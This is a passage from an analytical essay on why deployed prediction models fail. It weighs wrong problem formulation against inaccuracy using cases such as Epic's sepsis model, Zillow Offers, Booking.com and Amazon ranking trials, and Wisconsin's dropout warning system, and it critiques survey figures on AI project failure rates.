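Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are ambiguous. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of health-record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

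Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

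Raji and colleagues treat this as a product its developer had not tested enough. The labels are another possible explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model was learning to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it.

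In a second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the scores gave doctors new information. They examined 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers evaluated the model three times, each time excluding more of its late predictions.

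| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

Before doctors had acted, the model was no better than guessing. Its inputs included antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment, as in the leakage example. Leakage does not account for the whole drop, because the researchers built a simple model that used no doctors' orders, and its AUC still fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third tests. Predicting sepsis early is hard even without leakage. Epic told Becker's, a trade publication, that other organisations using the same model had reported benefits for patients.

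### What the revised model changed

By then Epic had replaced the model. Becker's reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) that the company had switched to Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis. Sepsis-3 requires organ damage and a suspected infection, which researchers usually identify from orders for a body-fluid culture and antibiotics. Epic also moved from logistic regression to a more flexible algorithm built from decision trees, and let hospitals tune it on their own records.

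Outside tests have found a clear improvement. In a 2025 study of one hospital's emergency department, the new version had an AUC of 0.90 and the old one 0.77. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often ordered for suspected sepsis).

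Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version of the model silently, so that its scores could not influence doctors. They report that it did not perform significantly worse before treatment, which holds for predictions made before doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics. With Sepsis-3 as the outcome, however, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order. A lactate order was also the most common first sign that doctors suspected sepsis in Kamran's study. The revised model therefore seems useful before doctors act, though less so than its headline score suggests.

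False alarms are still a serious problem. In the study by Wong and colleagues, staff would have to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. The usual way of scoring such models hides part of this burden. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) first gave each patient a single score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This method ignores earlier false alerts about patients who later develop sepsis. It gave an AUC of 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each prediction separately, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. They used a version not tuned to the local hospitals, but in the four health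 systems that had tuned it, the equivalent AUC was 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours.

The definition of sepsis that a model should predict is also still unsettled. Dutta and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 from the same scores by changing only the definition of sepsis. In *Comparison of sepsis definitions as automated criteria*, 21,550 hospital encounters met Sepsis-3 and 12,494 met the definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, but only 7,763 met both. Epic changed the label, the algorithm and the training procedure together, so we can't tell from these studies how much of the improvement came from each.

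### Zillow's home purchases

Zillow, an American property website, bought, renovated and resold homes through Zillow Offers. The company had to estimate what each home would later sell for and offer the owner a price that left room for its costs. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business. Zillow (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. According to Michigan Public (2021), it had bought 9,680 homes in that quarter, so the write-down was roughly $31,000 per home. Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) reports that the whole homes division lost $422 million.

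Zillow's own explanation supports the fourth view. The company said home prices had proved far harder to forecast than it expected. A Bank of America review of more than 300 Zillow-owned homes, described in Fortune (2021), also found that the company had overpaid in some cities. In Austin, Zillow's purchase prices implied that homes had gained an average of 27% a year since their last sale, while a standard index had risen 6% a year over five years. The comparison is rough because Austin's market was unusually hot during the pandemic. The review also covered only homes Zillow had not yet sold, which may have included a disproportionate share of bad purchases. Labour shortages added to the losses by delaying renovations and sales.

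The other explanation is adverse selection, in which people are more likely to accept offers that are too generous. Suppose 100 homes will each resell for $300,000, and Zillow's model estimates $320,000 for half of them and $280,000 for the rest, so its average error is zero. Zillow offers each owner its estimate, and the owners have a fair idea of what their homes are worth. If 80% of those with high offers accept and 20% of those with low offers do, Zillow buys 40 homes for $20,000 too much and 10 for $20,000 too little. It overpays by an average of $12,000 on the homes it buys.

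In symbols, the model estimates E[price | X], the average resale price of homes with features X. To set its offers, Zillow needs E[price | X, the owner accepts], which is lower when owners know something that X leaves out. Competitors made this criticism at the time. Value the Markets' *Zillow share price down 20% as Q3 results disappoint* (2021) quotes a co-founder of Opendoor, a rival home-buying company, who believed that Opendoor's more accurate prices had left Zillow with a huge adverse selection problem. The co-founder had an interest in saying so and gave no figures. He or she also attributed the adverse selection to inaccuracy, so the remark fits both explanations.

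### A perfect predictor of the same target

One way to classify a past failure is to apply the oracle that Chouldechova and colleagues imagined for child-welfare hotlines. Suppose the developers had a perfect predictor of the same target, and everyone had used it for the same decision at the same time. If the failure would still have happened, the formulation was wrong; otherwise, the fault lay in the data, the engineering or the model's accuracy. A perfect detector of substitute exam-takers would have protected the innocent students in Britain, but a perfect predictor of medical spending would still have passed over the sicker patient.

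Whether greater accuracy would have made Epic's first model more useful depends on when its predictions arrived. A perfect predictor of its target would identify the patients whom doctors were going to treat and bill for sepsis. Doctors could treat those patients sooner if the prediction came hours ahead, but would learn nothing from it if it came only as treatment began. Whatever the timing, it would miss the patients whose sepsis doctors never recognised, whom an early-warning system should help most, and that is a failure of formulation. The model was also far from perfect on its own target, so better engineering could have helped the other patients.

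The revised model fits the fourth view better. Its main fault is the number of false alarms, and a perfect predictor of Sepsis-3 would raise none. Timing is still a weakness of the target. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Dutta and colleagues found a median warning of 3.4 hours at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. An alert that was always correct but gave no more notice than that would often come too late. The target also leaves out patients who never received cultures and antibiotics.

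Zillow's overpayments count as a failure of accuracy, because a perfect forecast of resale prices would have shown which offers were too high and left owners with no private knowledge to exploit. But nobody can forecast house prices perfectly, and Zillow could also have reduced its losses by changing the question. In the example, it could lower its offers to allow for the expected $12,000 overpayment, then check who accepts the lower offers. The fault that the test identifies is therefore not always the easiest one to fix.

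Resale prices could show how much adverse selection contributed. If the whole market fell short of Zillow's forecasts, homes whose owners refused its offers would also have sold for less than it predicted. If adverse selection was the cause, the shortfall would appear mainly in the homes Zillow bought.

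## How often problem formulation is the cause of failure

Applying the oracle test to a failure takes detailed knowledge of the project, and nobody has done it for a representative sample. Claims about how often formulation is to blame mostly rest on surveys and interviews of people who work on AI projects. These people often say that the problem was misunderstood, but the surveys differ in their respondents, their definitions of failure and the answers available to choose from.

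### RAND's interviews and the 80% figure

RAND, an American research institute, published the most widely quoted study, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers with at least five years' experience building models. According to Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check*, about 50 worked in industry and the rest in academia.

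The researchers sorted the industry answers into five root causes. According to TechSpot, the most common is that leaders misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem they want AI to solve. The other four are a lack of suitable data, engineers who care more about new technology than about the users' problem, too little investment in infrastructure, and tasks that are too hard for current AI. The academics described other obstacles, including badly structured data and pressure to publish.

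RAND's first cause only partly overlaps with bad formulation. RAND's discussion of leadership failures also covers leaders who underestimate how long it takes to acquire and clean data, which is closer to the fourth view. A team can also understand the purpose and still choose a bad label, as the developers of the hospital cost algorithm did.

People also cite RAND for the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. RAND's researchers interviewed people about the causes of failure, which can't produce a failure rate, and took the number from outside estimates. Older versions of it trace back to Gartner, a market research firm. In INFORMS's *Why Data Science Projects Fail* (2023), the practitioner Douglas Gray quotes a Gartner forecast that through 2022 "only 20% of analytic insights will deliver business outcomes". The introduction to *A survey study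 of success factors in data science projects* (2022) gives the same forecast as 80% of insights failing, and quotes another Gartner forecast that 80% of data science projects would "remain alchemy, run by wizards". UQ Business School's *Question the hype*, to which Gray also contributed, gives 80% as the share of AI projects that fail.

It is unclear whether RAND's number comes from these forecasts. One concerns insights and the other concerns working methods, so neither counts failed projects. A project that profits from two of its ten insights has succeeded, even though 80% of its insights yielded no profit. The claim has kept changing since. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a framework for companies choosing AI products, credits RAND with finding that most AI projects never reach production, which RAND's interviews could not have measured.

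### The 95% figure

In August 2025, newspapers reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote for Project NANDA, a group connected with the MIT Media Lab. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects.

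Challapally and colleagues report that 60% of organisations investigated a tool designed for a specific task, 20% piloted one and 5% successfully implemented one. They don't say whether the three percentages are of the same group of organisations. If they are, then out of every 100 organisations, 40 never investigated such a tool, another 40 investigated one but never piloted it, and 20 ran a pilot. Five of those 20 succeeded, a failure rate of 75%. For general chatbots, Challapally and colleagues do divide implementations by pilots, which gives a success rate of about 83%. For task-specific tools, they instead give a failure rate of 95%.

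The report's definition of success also varies. In one place it means reaching production. In another it means a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit that users or executives have noticed. The appendix defines it as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable indicators. Fortune (2025) described the successful 5% as pilots that rapidly increased revenue. It also gave sample sizes of 150 interviews and 350 employees, which don't match the report's. BigDATAwire objected that a pilot counts as a failure if it brought some benefit but no sustained profit.

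Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, read the report several times without finding where the 95% came from, and called on its authors to release their data or retract it. Raynovich (2025) quotes this criticism in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* and adds that NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), which the report recommends as a remedy. Raynovich's own evidence is a database of more than 130 corporate success stories, which he admits is biased towards success. Romero (2025) points out in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* that a Wharton report two months later found that 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI.

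Even a reliable failure rate would not show how many projects had the wrong target. Challapally and colleagues asked people to rate how often they encountered five barriers, and the highest-rated was unwillingness to adopt new tools. The others were output quality, poor user experience, lack of executive sponsorship and difficulty managing change. None of the five was automating the wrong task, so a company that had done this could only have reported it under another barrier.

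The report contains some indirect evidence about formulation. When the researchers asked executives to divide an imaginary $100 between departments, sales and marketing received at least half. Challapally and colleagues attribute this partly to how easily companies can measure results such as email response times, and think that less visible work in finance and operations often pays better. If so, many companies choose a project's purpose because its results are easy to measure.

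### Profits and abandoned agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which 1,719 people in 97 countries answered in May and June 2026. Only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier, although 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

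The remaining 63% is not a failure rate, because some respondents who saw no effect on the whole organisation's profit still reported savings or extra revenue in particular departments. The survey also did not establish why projects had disappointed. The 6% of respondents whose organisations gained most from AI were twice as likely as others to report a defined process for measuring its effects. Measurement may help companies choose better projects, or companies that measure effects may be more likely to find them.

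Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports that 74% of large enterprises surveyed had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deploying it. SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) attributes the abandonments to "unclear business value". SnapLogic sells software that connects companies' data and applications, so it has an interest in how companies explain such failures. Hale's *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (2026), published a day later and apparently covering the same survey, attributes them to "unclear goals".

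Those are different faults. A company that wants to shorten its customers' waiting times has a clear goal, even if it can't say how much money shorter waits are worth, but one that wants "an agent for customer service" may not have decided what the agent should achieve. Gartner also combines causes in its forecast, reported by PPC Land, that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls. None of these figures shows how many agents failed because companies gave them the wrong task.

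### Surveys that ask about causes

The most useful survey on this question is *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), which asked practitioners to list, in their own words, the top three problems that lead projects to fail. The researchers analysed the first problem on each list. Among 139 answers, difficulty in understanding the problem was the most common, followed by data quality and managing expectations. This is good evidence that practitioners regard formulation as a leading cause of failure, but the answers varied widely, so the most common one could still account for a minority of them. Respondents were also giving general opinions rather than describing particular failed projects that someone else could check.

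All the participants interviewed for *Why Data Science Projects Fail* (2023) called understanding the business problem the most critical step, and the paper includes the choice of target variable in that step. Gray likewise ranks misunderstanding the problem as the main reason for failure in his experience. But a critical step may rarely go wrong, so its importance doesn't show how often it causes failure.

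A survey's answer options can determine how often problem formulation is reported as a cause of failure. *State of ML 2020*, the survey behind *Who Needs MLOps* (2021), asked data scientists to rate 16 obstacles, including messy data, small budgets and trouble deploying models. The closest to problem formulation was "unclear or unrealistic expectations", and no option clearly covered a model that accurately predicted the wrong thing.

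Classifying the causes of failure can also hide formulation faults by spreading them across categories. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) draws on about 160 sources to list reasons why organisations abandon AI systems or decide not to build them. It puts unmeasurable target variables and inappropriate success criteria under development problems, and poor scoping under organisational dynamics. A count by category would therefore split formulation faults between two groups and mix them with small datasets and weak leadership.

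| Source | Who answered and when | What it counted | Was formulation separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Needs MLOps* | Data scientists, 2020 | Obstacles in daily work | No |
| RAND | 65 data scientists and engineers, published 2024 | Failures in the interviewees' experience | Partly; included in leadership failures |
| *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* | Practitioners who gave 139 answers, published 2024 | Main problem leading to project failure | Yes, as problem understanding |
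| Challapally and colleagues | 52 organisations and 153 leaders, 2025 | Lack of successful implementation, with varying definitions | No |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in 97 countries, 2026 | Any effect on operating profit | No |
| SnapLogic | Enterprises, 2026 | Abandoned agent projects | No; "unclear business value" |

### What researchers saw inside companies

Field researchers can watch a project go wrong instead of asking about it afterwards. For *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (2024), Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed AI developers at a multinational fashion company for four years and compared two projects by the same team. The team's tool for distributing products to shops succeeded, but its later tool for improving "retail productivity" failed, so inexperience doesn't explain the failure.

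Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) describes two projects. The first had about ten specialists to consult, who all had the same boss, did the same task and regarded it as central to their jobs. The second involved nearly 200 store managers who reported to different people and ran very different shops. The researchers conclude that the structure of the work determined whether the developers could learn what they needed to know.

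The tool may also have failed because of its target, the ratio of sales to payroll costs, which many managers considered peripheral to running a shop well. As an invented example, suppose a shop sells $100,000 of goods that cost it half that, and pays $20,000 in wages. Its ratio is 5, and it has $30,000 left. If it cuts wages to $15,000 and sales fall to $84,000, the ratio improves to 5.6, but the shop has only $27,000 left. The researchers don't report that this happened, but the example shows why a manager might reasonably ignore the tool, which a survey could record as resistance to new technology.

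A second field study, by Katherine Kellogg, Batia Wiesenfeld and Karunakaran, is evidence that formulation isn't the cause of every failure. According to MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* (2026), they spent two years at a medical centre and a law firm that had both encouraged staff to develop generative AI tools. The medical centre had 141 tools in use across the organisation by the end, and the law firm had three. The researchers found no meaningful difference in how suitable AI was for the problems each had chosen. But the medical centre gave staff continuing technical help and credit for the work in performance reviews, while more than 80% of the law firm's participants dropped out. Two organisations can't establish a general rule, and the number of tools in use doesn't show how many achieved their purpose.

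Even detailed accounts leave room for disagreement about the cause. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Avoid ML Failures by Asking the Right Questions* describes three projects whose models did well in tests but brought no benefit:

- A retailer wanted to know which customers would go bankrupt. Its records flagged a default only after a court ruling, about a year after the customer stopped paying, so the model had learned from information it would not have in use.
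- A bank built a system to set the most profitable terms for each mortgage. In a live trial it earned more than most credit officers did, but none of them kept using it, because their bonuses depended on the number of loans they sold.
- The brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev predicted how likely each business customer was to buy under different types of promotion. The predictions were good, but sales did not rise, because what mattered was the brand on offer, and other managers chose that.

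By the oracle test, the retailer's project failed because of data and engineering, since a perfect prediction of next year's defaults would have been useful. The bank's and the brewer's projects failed because of formulation. The bank would not have used even a perfect model, and at the brewer a perfect model would have confirmed that changing the discount made little difference. But the bank could have solved its problem by changing the bonuses without changing the model, so a survey might just as reasonably list the cause as incentives or poor adoption.

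### Errors in both directions

People tend to find the cause of a failure outside their own department. The engineers and data scientists in RAND's study most often blamed leaders. Challapally and colleagues surveyed both executive sponsors and users, whose top answer was that people would not adopt new tools. Both answers could describe the same project. Gray is an exception and blames both business staff and data scientists.

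Many of the counts also mix projects that never launched with systems that harmed people in use. A measure of how many projects reach production would count the hospital cost algorithm and Epic's first sepsis model as successes and Amsterdam's Smart Check as a failure, even though the city stopped Smart Check after a pilot revealed the problems. Chappidi and Singh note that abandoning a system can be the right decision, for instance when it doesn't work. A high abandonment rate could mean that companies formulate problems badly, or that they are good at noticing when they have.

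Wrong targets are also harder to notice than bad predictions. Suppose 40 deployed projects fail, 20 because of a wrong target and 20 because of faulty data. The companies notice 15 of the data failures, because the predictions turn out wrong, but only 5 of the wrong targets, because the predictions keep matching the labels. In a survey of these companies, formulation would account for 5 of the 20 reported failures, or a quarter, when its true share is half.

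Hindsight can instead push the estimate too high. After almost any failure, someone can say that the team should have understood the business better. If interviewees describe 6 of the 15 data failures this way, the survey's count of formulation failures will be 11 out of 20, or 55%. Nobody knows how large either error is in practice, so a survey's percentage could be well above or below the truth. The evidence supports the claim that practitioners often name formulation as a cause, and in some studies name it more than any other, but it does not support any particular estimate of the share of failures that formulation causes.

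### A register of deployments

Collecting better data would start with a list of systems that companies and governments have deployed, including those that seem to work. Before launch, each organisation would record the system's purpose, its target variable, the decision it guides and an outcome, not drawn from the training labels, that would show whether the purpose had been met. For a care programme, that outcome might be patients' laboratory results instead of their bills. Independent auditors would later measure the outcome and, where a system had failed, apply the oracle test.

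This would be expensive, but auditors could work from a random sample. About 100 failures would be enough to estimate the share caused by problem formulation to within 10 percentage points. If one deployment in five fails, auditors would need to examine around 500 deployments to find that many. They would also have to agree on how to classify cases like the bank's, perhaps by recording several causes for each failure.

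Existing records fall short of this. Incident databases, like the one Raji and colleagues used, contain only harms that someone noticed and reported, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. The Dutch register lists the purpose of public algorithms, but its performance claims can be wrong, as they were for Smart Check. Recording the purpose before launch is especially important, because otherwise a company whose model finds expensive patients instead of sick ones can later say it always meant to find expensive ones.

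## Whether a more accurate model brings a better outcome

If inaccurate predictions were the main obstacle, organisations that made a model more accurate should have seen better results. A few have measured both accuracy and results. Some replaced a working model with a more accurate one, which tests the effect of the extra accuracy. Others compared people who had a model's help with people who did not, which tests only whether the predictions help at all.

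### Booking.com's trials

By 2019 the travel website Booking.com had about 150 models in use, for tasks such as guessing whether a customer was planning a family trip or choosing which reviews to show. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), by Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez, who worked there, describes what the company had learned. The company judges each model by a randomised trial. Some customers get the new model and others get the current one, and staff compare a business measure between the two groups, such as conversion, the share of visitors who book.

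The researchers examined 23 trials, each comparing a new model with one already shown to be valuable. For each trial, they calculated the change in the business measure and the change in the offline score, which is measured on past data. The offline score was AUC for models that classify and mean reciprocal rank for models that order a list. (An item in fourth place has a reciprocal rank of 1/4.) According to Data Science Central's *Surprise*, most of the new models had better offline scores, but the correlation between the two changes was −0.1.

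With 23 cases, a correlation of −0.1 has a 90% confidence interval of roughly −0.44 to 0.26, which rules out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one. Random variation in the trial results would also pull the correlation towards zero. Every new model was compared with one that already worked, so the result applies to late improvements. Booking.com's machine learning projects still tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects.

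Bernardi and his co-authors suggest several reasons for the missing correlation. A product may already have gained all it can from better predictions. Customers can also find very accurate predictions unsettling. In another case, a model became better at predicting clicks by recommending hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. Customers clicked to compare them, had too many options, and booked less. Only this last case clearly involves a wrong target, so the missing correlation is weaker evidence for the first view than it may seem.

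Another reason is that a new model usually agrees with the old one, which makes any benefit hard to detect. Motohashi's slides on the paper, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019), give an example in which the old model is right about 80% of customers. The new model corrects half of the old model's errors but makes new errors on 5% of customers, so accuracy rises to 85% and the two models disagree on only 15%.

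Suppose that 10% of customers book, and a correct prediction raises a customer's chance of booking by 2 percentage points. The new model then raises the overall booking rate by 0.1 points. A conventional trial would need about 1.4 million customers in each group to detect this reliably. If the company compares only customers about whom the models disagree, the difference is 0.67 points and the trial needs about 32,000 customers in each group. Booking.com designs its trials this way, but as successive models become more alike, they disagree about fewer customers, so the company has fewer to test.

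The company often gained more by changing the problem than by improving a model for the existing one. To learn how flexible customers are about dates, for example, a team can predict how many alternative dates a customer is considering or the chance that the customer will change dates. The two versions need different training data. In another project, the company switched from inferring customers' preferences from clicks to analysing the text of guests' reviews. Bernardi and his co-authors conclude that the best problem is often not the first that comes to mind. They support this with a series of trials on one recommendation product, in which changes to the problem and other changes brought statistically significant gains. Because the researchers chose a successful product, the trials show that reformulation can help but not how often it does.

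### Product search at Amazon

At Amazon, offline scores predicted customers' behaviour much better. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of search models in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* For each pair, they showed customers lists that mixed both models' results, and counted how many units customers bought from each. They then checked whether the model whose results sold more units also had the better offline score, calculated on about two million past searches.

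| Label used for the offline score | Agreement with customers' purchases |
|---|---|
| Whether a customer bought the product | 94–97% |
| Number of units bought | 94–97% |
| Estimated probability of purchase | 66–78% |

These figures cover the 101 pairs with a statistically significant difference in purchases. Each row gives a range because the score was calculated in different ways. Every row uses the same models and customer choices, so the gap between the rows comes from the label. With the best labels, which recorded almost exactly what the company wanted to increase, a better offline score nearly always meant more sales.

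The Amazon and Booking.com results conflict less directly than they seem to. The Amazon researchers asked which model would win, while Booking.com asked whether a larger offline gain brought a larger business gain. A company could pick every winner and still be unable to predict the size of the gains. Amazon also had far more data on purchases than a travel site can collect.

Airbnb, whose users typically travel only twice a year, had an experience closer to Booking.com's. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Airbnb's offline scores are often inconsistent with conversion. One cause is selective labels. The records cover only homes that the old model displayed, so they don't show what users would have done with the homes it left out. An offline test at Airbnb takes an hour or two and a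 conventional trial takes weeks, so the company added a middle stage in which users see results from both models in one list. This stage needs about one-fiftieth the traffic of a conventional trial.

Even an accurate model may have little influence on what people see. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) examines an advertising system in which models first gather candidate advertisements by several routes and then narrow them down. Offline scores generally tracked revenue more closely at the narrowing stage than at the gathering stage. Improvements to a minor route have little effect on the final selection, so the paper recommends giving one route most of the weight to keep offline scores closely tied to revenue.

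### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about pupils and their schools to estimate each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It then labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk, and counsellors used the labels to decide whom to look at first when a new class arrived. Liu and colleagues report that the system ran from 2012 to 2023. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines its accuracy and its effect.

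The scores ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80 across about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. But the scores were too pessimistic, especially for White pupils. In groups where 80% of pupils graduated, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils had scores close to 0.6. A school that worked from the highest predicted risk to the lowest would have reached these White pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out. Better calibration could fix this without changing the target.

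The researchers estimated the effect on graduation with a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and below a cutoff. The state added a margin of about 0.03 to each pupil's score and labelled the pupil high-risk if the result was below 0.785. Pupils scoring 0.754 and 0.756 are almost identical, but the first is labelled high-risk and the second moderate-risk. Any jump in graduation rates at the cutoff is therefore probably due to the label and the help that came with it.

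Among 1,888 pupils near this cutoff, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −2 to 11.6. The estimated effect of a moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one was 2.2 points, with an interval of −2.7 to 7.1. Both results are compatible with no effect. The first is also compatible with a large effect, since 5 points is about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The method does not measure the effect on pupils far below the cutoff, who were at the greatest risk.

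Earlier experiments with similar systems found little benefit. In a trial across 73 schools in three Midwestern states, schools that adopted a warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. This may be because schools receive a score without guidance on how to respond. In Wisconsin, about two-thirds of districts regularly logged in to see their scores, but the state did not prescribe what to do about them, and Liu and colleagues note that nobody systematically recorded what schools did.

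Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local income. Of the 11% of pupils rated lowest by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those rated lowest by the school-level model. The difference is small because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by wealth. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of all dropouts.

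They argue that the remaining difference doesn't matter. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so 11% is 7,150 pupils. If help raises each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping the pupils on either list would produce about 358 extra graduates. Pupils on the school-level list also had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help.

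This assumes that help adds the same number of points for both groups. If help instead prevented one dropout in eight, the full model's list, with about 2,790 future dropouts, would yield about 349 extra graduates, and the school-level list, with about 2,290, would yield about 286. Individual scores would then be worth having, but the data on graduation effects are too imprecise to tell which assumption is right. A school-level list also misses struggling pupils in successful schools. In practice, though, it can direct money to smaller classes or better buildings, which no individual score can do. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this made it "much more actionable".

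### Alerts from heart recordings

Some deployed predictors have improved outcomes in randomised trials. In one trial, a model used ECGs to predict which patients were at high risk of death and sent their doctors a warning. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of such trials, reports that this one covered 15,965 hospital patients under 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The benefit was mainly among patients the model had rated high-risk, whose death rate was 31% lower with warnings (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%).

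A second trial, with 43,234 patients, used a model to detect a type of heart attack in which a blocked artery needs urgent reopening. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that the median time from arrival to treatment in the emergency department fell from 96 minutes to 82. The model detected a condition that doctors already knew how to treat, and the treatment works better the sooner it starts.

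In both trials the model's target was close to the project's purpose, and the alert reached a doctor who could act on it immediately. The mortality model predicted risk rather than uplift, but the patients at highest risk benefited most, which was not true of the customers and students in the earlier trials of retention offers and reminders. In Wisconsin, however, pupils received a label in middle school, and schools had to work out for themselves how to help them graduate years later.

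A usable alert may not change a patient's care. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a trial of a model that looks for hearts pumping too little blood, which doctors can confirm with an ultrasound scan. The trial tracked scans and deaths as secondary measures. In the alert group, 17.1% of patients had a scan and 4.3% died, compared with 17.3% and 4.5% in the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant. If alerts do not lead to more scans, a more accurate model may not help either.

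These trials are good evidence that prediction can save lives, but none of them compared a more accurate model with a less accurate one, so they don't show how much the hospitals would gain from a more accurate model.

### Better predictions or more places

An organisation with money to spend can improve its predictions or help more people. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, works out when each is the better choice. Let w be how much a person would gain from help, and let α be the share of the population that a programme can afford to help. The programme picks the people with the highest predicted gains. If its model explains a share γ² of the variation in w, then

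(gain from a small increase in α) / (gain from an equal increase in γ) ≈ γ/α

Suppose a tutoring programme has places for 1% of pupils, and its model explains 1% of the variation in how much they would benefit. Then α is 0.01, γ is 0.1 and the ratio is 10. The programme should add places unless doing so costs more than ten times as much as an equal increase in γ. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as finding a job, Perdomo's formula gives a ratio of about 104 with the same α and γ.

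The result assumes that the second view's problem is already solved and the model predicts how much people would gain from help. It also assumes that most people would benefit. It doesn't apply to jail or fraud investigations, where greater capacity could mean harming more people.

Many programmes aim to reach the people in greatest need, whether or not those people would gain most. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2025) finds that, for this aim, small improvements in prediction help most when a model explains almost none of the variation in need or almost all of it. Most current systems fall between these extremes, where expanding a programme's capacity to serve people usually helps more than improving its predictions.

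Suppose that a city of 10,000 people wants to find the 1,000 in greatest need, and that the model's scores and people's need follow a bivariate normal distribution.

| Variation in need explained by the model | People the city can visit | People in greatest need it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 |
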